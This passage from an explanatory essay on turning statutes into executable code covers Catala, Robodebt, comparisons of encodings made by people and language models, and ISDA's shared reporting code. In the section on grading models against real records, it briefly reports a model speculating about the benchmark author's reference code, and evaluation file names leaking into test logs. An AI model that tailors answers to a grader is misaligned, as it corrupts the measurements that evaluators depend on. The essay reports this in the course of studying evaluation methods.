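This is an example of Hart's penumbra, even though the statute is full of numbers. Catala moves the doubtful word out of the calculation and into the input, which at least makes the decision visible. Grimmelmann describes another language, s(LAW), which represents ambiguity and official discretion by returning a separate answer for each way of resolving the doubt. For the cabin, it could return both tax bills. That might help an adviser, but the tax authority still has to send a single bill.

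Encoding is also slow. Merigoux and colleagues needed four two-hour sessions with tax lawyers to encode about 15% of the section, up to paragraph (b)(4). They left paragraph (c), among other parts, for later. That paragraph allows a reduced exclusion to people who have to sell early for reasons such as a new job or ill health. Someone who moved for work after one year could exclude up to $125,000 under it, but the partial encoding would tax the entire gain. They thought a small team could encode the whole Internal Revenue Code in a few years. They made that estimate before language models could draft such code, and it doesn't address how often different encoders would interpret the same provision differently.

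### What the compiler proof covers

Agencies run their software in many programming languages, some of them decades old, so the Catala compiler translates Catala programs into other languages. Few ordinary languages have default terms, but many let part of a program stop and send a signal to the part that called it. The compiler uses these signals to imitate a default term that comes out empty or in conflict.

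An error at this step could affect every statute encoded in Catala, so Merigoux and colleagues proved the translation scheme correct with F*, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Their theorem implies that if a default term evaluates to some value, its translation evaluates to the same value. The translated program does not mirror every step of the original, as they had hoped to show, because it delays evaluating an exception until the value is needed. They instead proved that the translations of a term before and after each step eventually reach a common point, which is enough for the final values to agree. The proof took about 3,500 lines and one person-month of work.

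The proof does not cover the whole compiler. It omits some features of the language and the earlier steps that turn Catala code into default terms. The compiler that people run also contains a separate version of the translation, about 100 lines long, which its developers compared with the proved version by eye.

The theorem does not rule out mistakes in encoding the statute, as Sileno's point about formal systems implies. If a programmer typed $520,000 instead of $500,000, every translated version would use $520,000 too.

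### An error in a benefits simulator, and a test on law students

Merigoux and colleagues also encoded the rules for French family benefits, which the state pays to households according to the number of dependent children. The rules are in 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders. The program determines which children count, computes a base amount from the household's income and location, adjusts it if parents or social services share custody, and then applies special rules near the age and income thresholds. It is about 1,500 lines long, including the text of the law.

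They compared its results with the government's online benefits simulator and found no differences in their test cases. Because the simulator did not handle children in the custody of social services, they also read its source code, which belongs to the open-source project OpenFisca. The code applied the income cap to families with a single child in France's overseas territories, although the law exempts them. The test cases had missed this error because none combined an overseas address, an only child and a high enough income. OpenFisca corrected the error after they reported it. Nobody showed that the system that pays the benefits had the same error, so families may have received a wrong estimate without receiving a wrong payment.

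The people who found the error by reading the code were experts in the language. To see whether lawyers could do the same, Merigoux and colleagues ran a study with 18 master's students in law at a Paris university, none of whom had programmed before. After a short introduction to the project and to section 121, the students read the code for that section's first paragraph for ten minutes and filled in a questionnaire. They filled it in again after 15 minutes of questions and answers with the designers. One question was whether they could certify that the code did exactly what the law said and nothing more.

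The code contained a deliberate error, a "less than or equal to" sign changed to "greater than or equal to" or the reverse. In the second round, seven students said they could certify the code, but only two of them had spotted the error. Merigoux and colleagues call this very encouraging after a two-hour course, but the other five were ready to certify code with a reversed comparison. In the two-year test, such a mistake could give the exclusion to people who had lived in the house for too short a time and refuse it to everyone who had stayed longer. The study was small, and the students were French lawyers reading an unfamiliar American statute, so experienced tax lawyers might do much better, though they would also have far more code to read.

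The usual alternative may well be worse. Merigoux and colleagues found that French agencies normally have their lawyers write a specification in ordinary language, which programmers turn into code, often without looking at the statute. Interviewees at one administration said programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers because the specification was unclear. The lawyers also write the test cases, and tight budgets limit how many they can write.

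### What French agencies run now

The French tax authority, the Direction générale des Finances publiques (DGFiP), calculates income tax with a program in M, a language it created in 1990. The researchers who first reconstructed how the system works found 80,000 lines of M and 6,000 lines of hand-written C code. DGFiP now publishes the M code, but outsiders can do little with it. In a 2022 paper in French, also titled *Catala*, Merigoux and the lawyer Liane Huttner show an expression from the code and conclude that only the person who wrote it could know which article of law it is supposed to represent.

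The published code is also incomplete. DGFiP runs the M program several times to assess one household, changing some variables to switch parts of the calculation on or off, and it did not publish the code that controls these runs. The researchers had to recreate that code when they wrote Mlang, a modern compiler for M that can replace the authority's old one.

*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reports that Mlang passed all 476 usable tests in DGFiP's private collection for 2018, and later the tests for incomes up to 2021. According to the project's own documentation, MLanguage's *The Mlang compiler*, passing the published random tests means that Mlang reproduces DGFiP's calculation, but not that the calculation follows the tax code. If the M program had implemented an article incorrectly in 1995, a perfect compiler would reproduce the error.

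DGFiP has been moving its production system to Mlang. The researchers closed their public copy of the compiler to changes on January 30, 2026, and code.gouv.fr's *Mlang* lists a copy in DGFiP's own repository that dates from about the same time. DGFiP therefore appears to have taken over the work. The move updates the software that processes the M code without changing the encoded law.

Replacing the encoding itself is at an earlier stage. Université Paris-Saclay's *The "Catala" project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) mentions two proofs of concept for Catala, one with DGFiP and one with the family benefits agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF). DGFiP's repository for its work on income tax in Catala gives an idea of how a system that sends out tax bills might be developed. Its labels mark issues that need a legal interpretation, issues under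 legal research, and issues whose interpretation DGFiP has validated. In effect, the authority is building the legal argument that C matches L one question at a time and recording who accepted each answer.

CNAF's current software, CRISTAL, is part of a code base of 6.9 million lines of COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960. Among other things, CRISTAL calculates housing benefits, which go to more than 5.5 million recipients and cost about €18 billion a year (Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani, 2022, *Règles, calcul et politique*). The rules have built up since 1945, and there are six ways to calculate the benefit.

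*Rules, Computation and Politics* describes how researchers, who could not get CRISTAL's source code, wrote their own version from the legal texts and took their questions to the ministry officials who draft the rules. The paper identifies three kinds of small choice that developers make without anyone noticing, which it calls imprecision, simplification and invisibilization. It also reports that nobody in the administration had an overview of the whole area of law, and that errors in the published legal texts were normal. These errors complicate matching C to L, because a programmer has to either reproduce the mistake or guess what the drafters meant, and either choice can go unnoticed in the code.

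It is hard to say how many such choices lead to wrong payments, because few people have checked. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* reviews earlier tests of encoded law and concludes that they mostly compared one program with another, or with an official calculator. Such a comparison cannot detect a mistake that both programs make. None of the tests compared results with independent records of real cases across different versions of a law.

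### Robodebt

Software that administers benefits sometimes breaks. Merigoux and colleagues describe a French military payroll system that had to handle 174 kinds of bonus and supplement, and paid one family three cents. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, caused harm even though it worked largely as its designers intended.

The scheme was meant to recover overpaid benefits. Australian unemployment and student benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The tax office held employers' reports of what they had paid each person, usually as one total for a period of up to a year. The Department of Human Services compared those totals with the income people had declared while on benefits. If the figures differed, it asked the person to explain, sometimes years later. When the person did not reply or could no longer find the payslips, the system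 divided the total evenly across the fortnights in the period and recalculated the benefit from those averages.

Take someone who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. There are 26 fortnights in a year, so total earnings are 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000. This person truthfully declares no income for the 13 fortnights on benefits. If the employer's report covers the full year, averaging gives

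A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000

for every fortnight, including those without any work. The actual income tests were more complicated, but suppose the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100. With an income of A$1,000, the person would be entitled to 550 − 0.5 × 900 = A$100.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
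| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received | none | A$550 |
| Benefit due on actual income | none | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | none | A$100 |
| Alleged overpayment per fortnight | none | A$450 |

The system would therefore claim A$5,850 (13 × A$450) from someone who owed nothing. Until early 2017, it would often have added a 10% penalty.

Averaging can also understate a real debt. If the same person had worked during the 13 fortnights on benefits and hidden it, their income would have been A$2,000 in each of those fortnights and their entitlement zero. They would owe all A$7,150, but averaging would again give a debt of only A$5,850. The annual total is the same in both cases, so a formula that uses only the total cannot distinguish an honest claimant from a dishonest one.

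### The legal findings

The government never defended averaging through to a court judgment. Deanna Amato, a former student, challenged her debt in the Federal Court with the help of a legal aid body. The department had demanded more than A$2,500 from her and taken her tax refund. In November 2019 the government agreed to orders declaring the demand invalid. The orders stated that the decision-maker had no evidence that could show she owed the money, because the calculation assumed she had earned the same amount every fortnight. The Solicitor-General had advised the government two months earlier that such debts had no proper legal basis, and the department stopped raising debts from averaging alone.

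A class action followed. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved its settlement in June 2021, he called the scheme a "shameful chapter" in the administration of social security. He found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government had agreed to repay what it had collected, cancel the remaining claims, and pay A$112 million in compensation, including legal costs. Reports often value the settlement at over A$1.8 billion, a figure made up mostly of the unlawful claims that were repaid or cancelled.

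In its July 2023 report, a Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, described Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging or any need to change the law. The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices.

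Some of the evidence it gathered led members of the class action to seek more compensation, arguing that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the Federal Court's approval.

### What review could have caught

Human officers' mistakes tend to vary. One officer might have averaged someone's income without thinking, while another noticed that the person had been out of work and called the employer. Before Robodebt, officers handled such discrepancies and could ask employers for pay records. The automated system treated everyone without payslips the same way, so a legal error in its instructions was repeated in every debt based on averaging alone.

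A debt claim based only on averaged income was unlawful even when the amount was correct. Someone who had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and declared nothing would have owed exactly what the system claimed, but the government still had to establish that the debt existed, and an average did not establish it without further evidence. Checking a sample of final figures could therefore have exposed the false debts, but it would not have made the correct ones lawful, because the requirement covered how the department reached a figure as well as the figure itself.

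A better encoding of the benefit rules might have helped a little. A Catala program stops if a value it needs is missing, so a faithful encoding that required the income for each fortnight could not have run on an annual total alone. But the department could still have split the total into 26 equal amounts and entered those. The program would then have applied the income test correctly to invented figures, just as it would calculate the wrong tax for a couple who misdescribed their cabin. To guard against this, the encoding would also have had to cover evidence, for instance by accepting an income figure only with a payslip or an employer's record for the same fortnight.

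Diver argues in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* that people have to interpret a written rule before applying it, which gives them a chance to question it, while self-executing code can take effect without anyone interpreting anything first. Under Robodebt, the first person to look closely at a debt was often the one who had received the letter, who usually couldn't see how the system had calculated it.

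The 2014 legal advice identified the problem before the launch, but the department went ahead. Another simple check would have been to recalculate a hundred averaged debts from the real payslips. For people with irregular work, the differences would have been obvious at once. Tests of encoded law have generally lacked independent records such as payslips.

Appeals also worked for the people who made them. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, and he set aside several more debts in the following months. An advantage of uniform errors is that finding one can be enough to correct them all. Every averaged debt depended on the same reasoning, so the first ruling could have led the department to fix or stop all of them. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and each decision bound the department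 only in that case. The department did not appeal to the level of the tribunal that did publish its decisions, and it kept the system running for more than two years.

The Royal Commission addressed both gaps in its recommendations. It called for departments to open the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions to independent experts, and for a body with the power to audit them. It also recommended that departments set up a process for telling their senior lawyers about tribunal decisions with wider legal significance.

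## What happens when different people and models encode the same law

France and Australia each ran a single encoding of their benefit rules, so nobody could compare it with a second team's encoding of the same text. If separate encodings of the same law give different answers, at most one can be right. Researchers have compared separate encodings by programmers, legally trained coders and language models.

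### Fifty-two versions of a speed limit

In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues asked 52 programmers to automate the enforcement of a speed limit, which seems easy to encode because a program only has to compare two numbers. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks. They received the speeds recorded by a Toyota Prius's on-board computer and the speed limits along its route. Working separately, each wrote a program that counted the violations on an hour-long commute and issued mock tickets.

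*Strict-ish liability?*, published by Practical Ethics, describes programs for enforcing a speed limit that issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The car in that case went over the limit on hills even with its cruise control set exactly to the limit. Suppose a car records its speed once a second and spends ten minutes slightly over the limit. The driver gets 600 tickets if each reading is a separate offence, one if an unbroken run of readings is a single offence, and possibly none if the program tolerates a few extra miles per hour. The legislators never chose between these interpretations because they did not have automated enforcement in mind.

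The instructions also affected the results. Students told to implement "the letter of the law", in particular, found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. Another group worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had reviewed. The researchers concluded that interpretations can vary widely unless the legislature or the enforcement agency takes precautions, such as writing a specification and testing the programs rigorously. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the students did not want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, though one said she would if she could build in an exception for herself.

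### Three coders and the Copyright Act

The West Point students had no legal training, which might explain some of the variation. In late 2020, researchers in Australia ran a two-week experiment with three research assistants who did have legal training and had already encoded legislation together. Each week the three worked separately for up to seven and a half hours on sections of the Australian Copyright Act. In the first week they encoded four exceptions that allow people to use a work for purposes such as study, criticism, parody and news reporting. Before the second week they met for two hours and agreed on a list of key terms, and then they encoded the sections that define copyright, the works it covers and what infringes it.

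The coders wrote "atoms", which are statements that can be true or false, such as "the work is literary", and combined them into if-then rules. The researchers then compared each pair of coders:

similarity = shared atoms / average number of atoms per coder

On average, the coders shared 4.27% of their atoms in the first week and 57.64% in the second. They shared none of their rules in the first week and 1.01% in the second.

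These figures make the coders seem further apart than they were. A program compared the text of the atoms, so two atoms with the same meaning but different names did not count as shared. The researchers then removed words such as "the" from the files, put verbs in the present tense and repaired rules that would not run. This raised the first week's atom similarity from 4.27% to 39.62% without any change in how the coders interpreted the law.

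The formula also gives a lower score when coders work at different levels of detail. One coder wrote a single atom for "research or study", while another wrote separate atoms for the two. If one coder writes 10 atoms and another writes 30, they can share at most 10. That is half the average of 20, so their similarity cannot exceed 50%.

Some of the differences could matter in court. An Australian court has considered separately whether an activity was "research" and whether it was "study", so a coder who merges the two risks departing from the law. The Act also lists five matters to which "regard shall be had" when deciding whether the use of a work for research or study is fair, but one of the three coders recorded these as plain facts instead of obligations.

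The two-hour meeting probably helped, but how much is unclear. The coders encoded new sections in the second week, which may have been easier. They also started that week with the same file of agreed atoms, so some increase in shared atoms was almost automatic. The file contained no rules, and the coders' rules barely became more similar until the researchers tidied them.

### A logic for obligations and exceptions

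The coders wrote their rules in defeasible deontic logic. Besides the exceptions that make rules defeasible, it can express obligations, permissions and prohibitions, which is what "deontic" refers to. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025), which describes a follow-up experiment on the same Act, gives an example with two rules, simplified here:

```
r31:  IF    copyright subsists in the work
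      AND   the person does not own the copyright
      AND   the work is literary
      THEN  OBLIGATORY not to reproduce the work

r40:  IF    the work is literary
      AND   the person's dealing with it is fair
      AND   the person uses it for research
      THEN  PERMITTED to reproduce the work
```

A student who copies an article for research may meet the conditions of both rules. To decide whether the copying is lawful, the program:

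1. finds a rule that supports a conclusion, such as r40 for "permitted";
2. finds every rule that supports the opposite, here r31;
3. tries to rebut each opposing rule, by showing either that one of its conditions is false or that it is weaker than a rule on the other side.

All of r31's conditions are true, and nobody has stated whether r31 or r40 is stronger, so the program draws no conclusion. Once the coder adds `r40 > r31`, which makes r40 the stronger rule, the copying is permitted. Catala stops with an error when two exceptions conflict, whereas a program in this logic continues without an answer on that point. The logic also has "defeaters", which can block a conclusion but cannot establish one. It can also express what follows from breaching a duty, such as a new duty to pay compensation.

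The follow-up tested a method meant to make coders write such rules more uniformly. Coders first break a sentence into a subject, a predicate and an object, with a qualifier if needed, and join these to name the atom. "Copyright subsists in the work" becomes `Copyright_Subsist_Work`. Next they mark obligations and permissions, separate the conditions from the consequence, and write the rule. The researchers trained eight law students in Dhaka and split them into two equal groups. Both groups encoded the definitions of copyright under the researchers' supervision, then the exceptions on their own.

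The table compares the two experiments. "Matched" figures count the items shared after the researchers tidied the names in the 2020 experiment, or paired items with the same meaning by hand in the follow-up.

| | Atoms, as written | Atoms, matched | Rules, as written | Rules, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions, 2020, no help | 4.27% | 39.62% | 0% | 16.85% |
| Exceptions, follow-up, no help | 46.83% | 58.22% | 18.05% | 37.5% |
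| Definitions, 2020, agreed terms | 57.64% | 84.86% | 1.01% | 38.72% |
| Definitions, follow-up, supervised | 88.9% | 97.53% | 86.7% | 97.33% |

The high scores in the last row are weak evidence for the method, because the same researchers supervised both groups and may have steered them towards the same answers. In the unsupervised work, which is a fairer test, the students did better than the Australian coders despite being new to encoding and not native English speakers. Working in groups of four may have evened out individual quirks. Still, the two groups' rules matched in meaning only 37.5% of the time.

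In both the original experiment and the follow-up, the coders had help with the definitions but not with the exceptions, so neither experiment can separate the effect of the help from any difference in difficulty between those sections.

### Encodings that look alike and encodings that decide alike

None of these scores measures whether two programs would decide a case the same way. One of the Australian coders encoded the words "other than a computer program" by adding a condition to a rule. Another wrote three rules, including an exception and a priority. The two versions share little text, but both are valid ways to encode the exclusion.

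A Dutch government website gives a simple case for comparing looks with decisions. It asks people about a planned activity and tells them whether they need a permit or have to notify the authorities. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, describes its rule for wind turbines. The owner must give notice if the turbine generates electricity, has a rotor more than two metres across, does not belong to a wind farm of three or more turbines, and is not in the North Sea. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers, and the duty applies to just one of them. Here is how some other encodings would compare with the official one:

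| Encoding | Resemblance to the official rule | Combinations decided differently |
|---|---|---|
| Four rules, each removing the duty if one condition fails | Low | 0 of 16 |
| The same four conditions, joined by "or" instead of "and" | Very high | 14 of 16 |
| The official rule without the North Sea condition | High | 1 of 16 |
| A program that always answers "no duty" | None | 1 of 16 |

Comparing the text of two encodings can mislead, because changing one word can reverse nearly every decision, while a complete rewrite may change none. Counting matching decisions can also mislead. The program that always answers "no duty" agrees with the official rule in 15 of 16 cases, as often as the encoding that merely omits the North Sea, but it misses the only case in which anybody has to give notice. A useful test therefore needs cases near each condition's boundary, and someone has to work out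 the correct answers.

*One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) applied competing readings of a calculation in Italy's electoral law to the votes from the 2022 general election. Which deputies were elected depended on the reading, and one reading reproduced the official result.

### Language models as encoders

Encoding law by hand is slow. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* cites anecdotal reports that a proficient coder encodes four or five pages of law a day and that many coders burn out. Language models could work much faster and produce many versions for comparison.

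Teams at Georgetown University tested this between June 2024 and February 2025, using the rules for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and SNAP (food assistance) in seven US states. The Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI* (2025) describes four experiments. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and GPT-4o about eligibility, tested how well a model could summarise official policy documents, had GPT-4o fill in a rules template with a particular state's values, and tried several ways of getting a model to write the eligibility code. The models did best with detailed prompts and simple policies, and the chatbots sometimes gave wrong information confidently. The team concluded in the Digital Benefits Network's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* that people had to review the results. These models are now several generations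 old, so their mistakes are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Graus used a newer model, GPT-5.1, and compared its encodings with ones that a government uses. The test covered 95 decision models from the Dutch website, including the one for wind turbines. Fifty determine which kind of rule applies to an activity, and 45 determine whether a submission meets the requirements. GPT-5.1 received the relevant articles of law and one worked example. In some runs it also received labels marking who does what in each sentence, a list of the questions and possible answers in the official version, or both. Five runs for each decision model and set of inputs produced 1,900 encodings.

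The list of questions and answers made the encodings 37–54% more similar in structure to the official ones, whereas the labels helped much less. But the generated encodings gave the official answer in only 51–53% of the test scenarios on average. Random guessing would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question, although some encodings choose among several outcomes. Graus also found that encodings with similar structures could reach different decisions, and that those with different structures could reach the same ones. GPT-5.1 often wrote smaller encodings, partly by leaving out steps that only pass a value along, which make up as much as half of some official encodings.

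GPT-5.1 ran without step-by-step reasoning in this experiment, so newer models that reason before answering might do considerably better. But the most useful help came from the finished official version, for which someone had already read the law and decided that the program needed an input about the North Sea. A government encoding a new statute would need an expert to list the inputs first.

### Code that a second model checks

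*Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model both to write the encoding and to check it. GPT-5 translates each provision into code that states when the provision applies, what compliance requires and how the provision affects others. A language-model verifier scores the draft from 0 to 5 on five criteria, such as whether the conditions reflect the article and its exceptions, and returns comments for the next draft. This process runs for up to ten rounds.

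The system can then apply the code to many cases. For each condition in the code, the system uses questions about who was responsible, what they had to do, when and where. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, returns "true", "false" or "not stated" for each question, based on the case description. The code uses these answers to determine whether there was a violation.

The question about time can determine the outcome. In one Korean case, an agency passed facial images to outside companies in June 2020 and published the details on its website in October 2021. A language model that judged the case directly classified the agency as compliant because the agency had disclosed the arrangement. But the law requires people to be able to look up this information at any time, so the agency had violated the law for more than a year.

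Kim and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines recall (the share of real violations that the system finds) with precision (the share of reported violations that are real):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Law | F1, small model alone | F1, best earlier method | F1, Code-as-Auditor | Recall, Code-as-Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 46.0 | 87.6 | 90.7 | 84.5 |
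| EU data protection law (GDPR) | 43.5 | 57.8 | 61.2 | 74.7 |
| Korean privacy law | 29.4 | 43.0 | 55.3 | 80.0 |

The Korean test used 406 real decisions by the country's privacy commission, and the system found 80% of the violations. Its precision, calculated from the formula, must have been about 42%, so more than half of the violations the system reported were not in the commission's decisions. That error rate might be acceptable for a tool that picks out cases for a lawyer to review, but not for one that issues fines. The real precision could be lower, because GPT-5 had condensed each decision into a short summary, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this may have removed distracting details and underrepresented borderline situations.

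Without the verifier, the generated code would not run, but more rounds of checking did not always help. After 14 rounds, the F1 score was 1.5 points below its peak on the AI Act, 12.7 below on the GDPR and 16.3 below on the Korean law. Kim and colleagues write that the loop ensures the code is well formed but does not show that it preserves the statute's meaning. If the writer and the verifier misread a provision in the same way, the verifier will not catch the mistake.

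### Grading the newest models against real records

Most tests of encoded law use one person's reading as the answer key. A model can then score well by interpreting the law as that person did, even if both are wrong. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* tests for this using the Korean rules on which firms count as small or medium-sized and so receive tax, finance and procurement benefits. Publicly listed companies state in each annual report whether they qualify. These reports provided 10,901 records from 1,677 firms for 2015 to 2023.

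The paper's hand-written encoding of the rules agreed with 89.1% of the records. In a sample of the disagreements, about a third seemed to involve the requirement that a firm be independent of larger groups, which the encoding omits. About another quarter seemed to involve grace periods that firms had used before the data began.

In November 2026 four language models encoded the same rules: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B. They received different selections of the law, and in some runs none at all. These are Gemini's results:

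| Law supplied to Gemini | Agreement with the author's encoding | Agreement with the firms' records |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the required provisions | 98.9% | 89.0% |
| A fixed list of the main provisions | 96.8% | 88.4% |
| None | 93.9% | 86.6% |

Gemini did about as well as the author when graded against the records, and almost perfectly when graded against the author's encoding. Giving it the right provisions instead of no law raised its score by 5.0 points against the encoding but only 2.4 against the records. Some of this difference arises because a closer copy of the encoding also repeats its errors, but the gap was larger than the author's calculation of that effect could explain. The extra text apparently helped Gemini reproduce the author's reading of the law, including the mistakes.

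The models did fairly well without any legal text, presumably because they had learned much of the law in training. The text mattered far more when a model neither knew a provision already nor reached the same result another way. In 2015, a transitional rule let some firms keep their status after the government changed the size limits. For those firms, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with 93.5% of the records when it had the rule and 34.8% when it did not. However, in the comparison planned in advance, no method of selecting provisions was better across all four models.

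The transitional rule is also ambiguous. It protected the firms until March 31, 2018. At the time, Korean law normally gave a firm that outgrew the limits three more years of benefits (a 2024 amendment raised this to five), but under the transitional rule, the firms it protects do not count as small or medium-sized under that grace period. This could mean that they cannot use the grace period while the protection lasts, in which case a firm above the limits could have kept its status until 2021. It could also mean that they can never use it, in which case the firm lost its status on April 1, 2018.

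The two readings give different answers for 189 records from 78 firms. The firms' own statements fit a permanent exclusion in 130 of these records and a temporary one in 59. The author and a practising lawyer also favour the permanent reading, but the author found no court decision or official interpretation that settles the question. The statements are useful evidence because a firm has little reason to deny a status that brings benefits. They are still self-assessments, and many of those that fit a temporary exclusion repeat the previous year's wording. The split was also close until the author corrected errors in extracting the statements from the reports, so this evidence is sensitive to mistakes in the data.

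A programmer can encode either reading without a bug. If a benchmark used only one of them as its answer key, it would mark a model wrong for choosing the other, even though the legal question is open. Models may also base their answers on guesses about the answer key. In a related test on German hospital rules, one response included notes speculating about "the benchmark author's reference code". The author had discarded an earlier round of tests because the names of evaluation files appeared in 33 of its 78 logs.

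Choosing the right version of a law can be difficult even when its meaning is clear. US tax authorities publish the amounts for each tax year the autumn before, so a program that picked the latest document in December would apply next year's amounts to this year's income. In one test, applying the previous year's law to 2,000 invented tax returns changed the tax by at least 1% on half of them.

The German hospital rules contain a standard that no encoding could reproduce. They set minimum numbers for certain procedures, but whether a hospital may continue to perform them also depends on whether insurers have "justified substantial doubts". Over four years of decisions, the share of below-minimum hospitals allowed to continue rose from 34% to 64%. A program that applied the threshold correctly would have missed this change, which depended on how people used their judgment.

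### One official encoding

A government could avoid competing versions by publishing its own code alongside each statute. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, promotes this as part of its work on rules as code. As *One Vote, Several Parliaments* explains, everyone who builds software from a statute must currently interpret the text independently. Germany has a programme called "Law as Code", with a three-year trial due in 2027, and the German state of Thuringia has tested the idea on building permits. Jersey, a self-governing island in the English Channel, published a report on the subject in 2026. (Banks that report derivatives trades have instead agreed on a shared interpretation within their industry.)

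Any government that publishes an encoding of a law has to decide whether the text or the code prevails when they give different answers. Suppose the Korean government had published an encoding in 2018 that permanently excluded the protected firms from the grace period. A firm that lost its benefits could have gone to court and argued that the exclusion was only temporary.

If the text prevails, the court can agree with the firm, and the code is only an official opinion about the law. Korea already treats its government's written interpretations this way. Officials generally follow them, but they do not bind the courts. But people who relied on the code may find out years later that it was wrong, and a government may not be able to get a court's approval in advance. In Australia the courts have the final say on what a statute means, but they rule only on actual disputes, so an agency can't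 ask them to certify an encoding before using it. The courts may also reinterpret a provision when a case with slightly different facts comes up.

If the code prevails, the firm loses. Businesses and citizens would know how the law applied to them once they agreed on the facts to enter. But programming errors would also become law. If an official encoding of the US tax code gave married couples an exclusion of $520,000 instead of $500,000, they would be entitled to exclude the extra $20,000 until someone with the power to change the law corrected the error.

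Legislators could also enact the text and the code together with equal authority. Drafting both at once would help because a programmer would probably have asked, before the rule took effect, whether the Korean exclusion was permanent. But few legislators could check the code they were voting on, as the French law students' trouble with Catala suggests. And if the two versions conflicted, a court would still have to choose between them.

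Who can correct the code matters almost as much as the order of precedence. An agency that can edit the code can fix mistakes quickly but could also change people's entitlements without any public decision. According to Robohub, the speed-limit researchers warned against leaving the encoding to outside contractors, because minor details can require a decision by someone with rule-making authority. They recommended a standards body for automated enforcement and code that anyone can inspect. At the same event, the legal scholar Harry Surden pointed out that private companies already make such decisions. The tax program TurboTax relies on many judgments about the law, which the US tax authority accepts more or less without question.

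A single official encoding would make everyone's software consistent, but not necessarily correct, as Robodebt showed. Publishing only one version also removes a way to find errors, because differences between independent encodings show where the text of the law is unclear. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* describes how researchers had language models encode provisions of EU law, then used a solver program to search for cases on which the encodings disagree. A government could do the same before publishing an official encoding, and ask its lawyers to decide those cases.

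## Derivatives trade reports generated from shared code

Banks that trade derivatives have to encode reporting rules from many countries. Traditionally, each bank has written its own software for each set of rules, but some now share a single encoding that an industry association maintains.

### Why regulators want the reports

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Banks make many of these contracts directly with each other or with customers instead of on an exchange, so before the 2008 financial crisis regulators knew little about who owed what to whom. In 2009 the leaders of the G20 countries agreed that firms should report such trades to trade repositories, central databases that regulators can search. ISDA's *OSC Consultation* (2026), a letter from the International Swaps and Derivatives Association to the Ontario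 Securities Commission (OSC), lists the aims of reporting as more transparent markets, less systemic risk and protection against market abuse.

The data are much less useful if firms fill in the same field in different ways. Regulators have agreed on a list of critical data elements, which defines common fields such as the amount of a trade. But DerivSource points out that each regulator adopts a different part of the list and adds its own fields, so every firm has to interpret every set of rules. In the EU, both parties to a trade generally have to report it. If they interpret a field differently, the repository receives two conflicting reports of one contract, and the regulator can't easily tell whether the parties disagree about the contract or only about how to fill in the form.

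### A shared model and a shared interpretation

ISDA released the first full version of its Digital Regulatory Reporting (DRR) code in November 2022, shortly before new US rules took effect. Firms can use the code to generate their reports or, as ISDA (2022) suggested at the launch, to check their own interpretation of the rules against the industry's.

DRR builds on the Common Domain Model (CDM), a standard way to describe trades as data. According to ISDA's *DRR and the CDM*, the model includes products, the parties and their roles, and events such as amendments and terminations. Working groups from more than 20 banks, asset managers, trade repositories and other institutions discuss what each reporting rule requires. Programmers then write the agreed interpretation as functions that take a CDM trade and return the fields of a report.

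As in Catala, the programmers attach the text of the regulation to the code. If the text is ambiguous, they can add the group's reasoning and the date. For example, the US rules require the identifier of whoever submits the data. According to a note dated March 9, 2022 in ISDA's *Modelling Guide*, programmers should first check whether the parties traded on a swap execution facility, a type of regulated trading platform, because if they did, the platform has to submit the report.

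### From a swap to a report

Suppose an insurer and a bank agree on a five-year interest rate swap for $50 million. The insurer will pay the bank a fixed 4% a year, and the bank will pay the insurer a floating rate that follows the market. The $50 million is the notional amount, which the parties use to calculate the interest but never exchange. If the floating rate is 3% in the first year, the insurer owes $2 million and the bank owes $1.5 million, so the insurer pays the bank the $500,000 difference.

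The bank's software turns its record of the swap into a report in four steps, which ISDA calls translate, enrich, transform and project:

1. It converts the bank's own record into a CDM object, which contains the parties, the two streams of payments (called legs) and the event, in this case a new contract.
2. It adds information from other sources, such as a reference database.
3. It runs a function for each field of the report and checks the result against validation rules.
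4. It writes the report in the file format that the repository requires.

In the third step, the function for "Event type" compares the event with a list of categories. A new contract gets the code TRAD and a termination gets ETRM. In the version printed in the *Modelling Guide*, an event that fits no category gets "ToDo".

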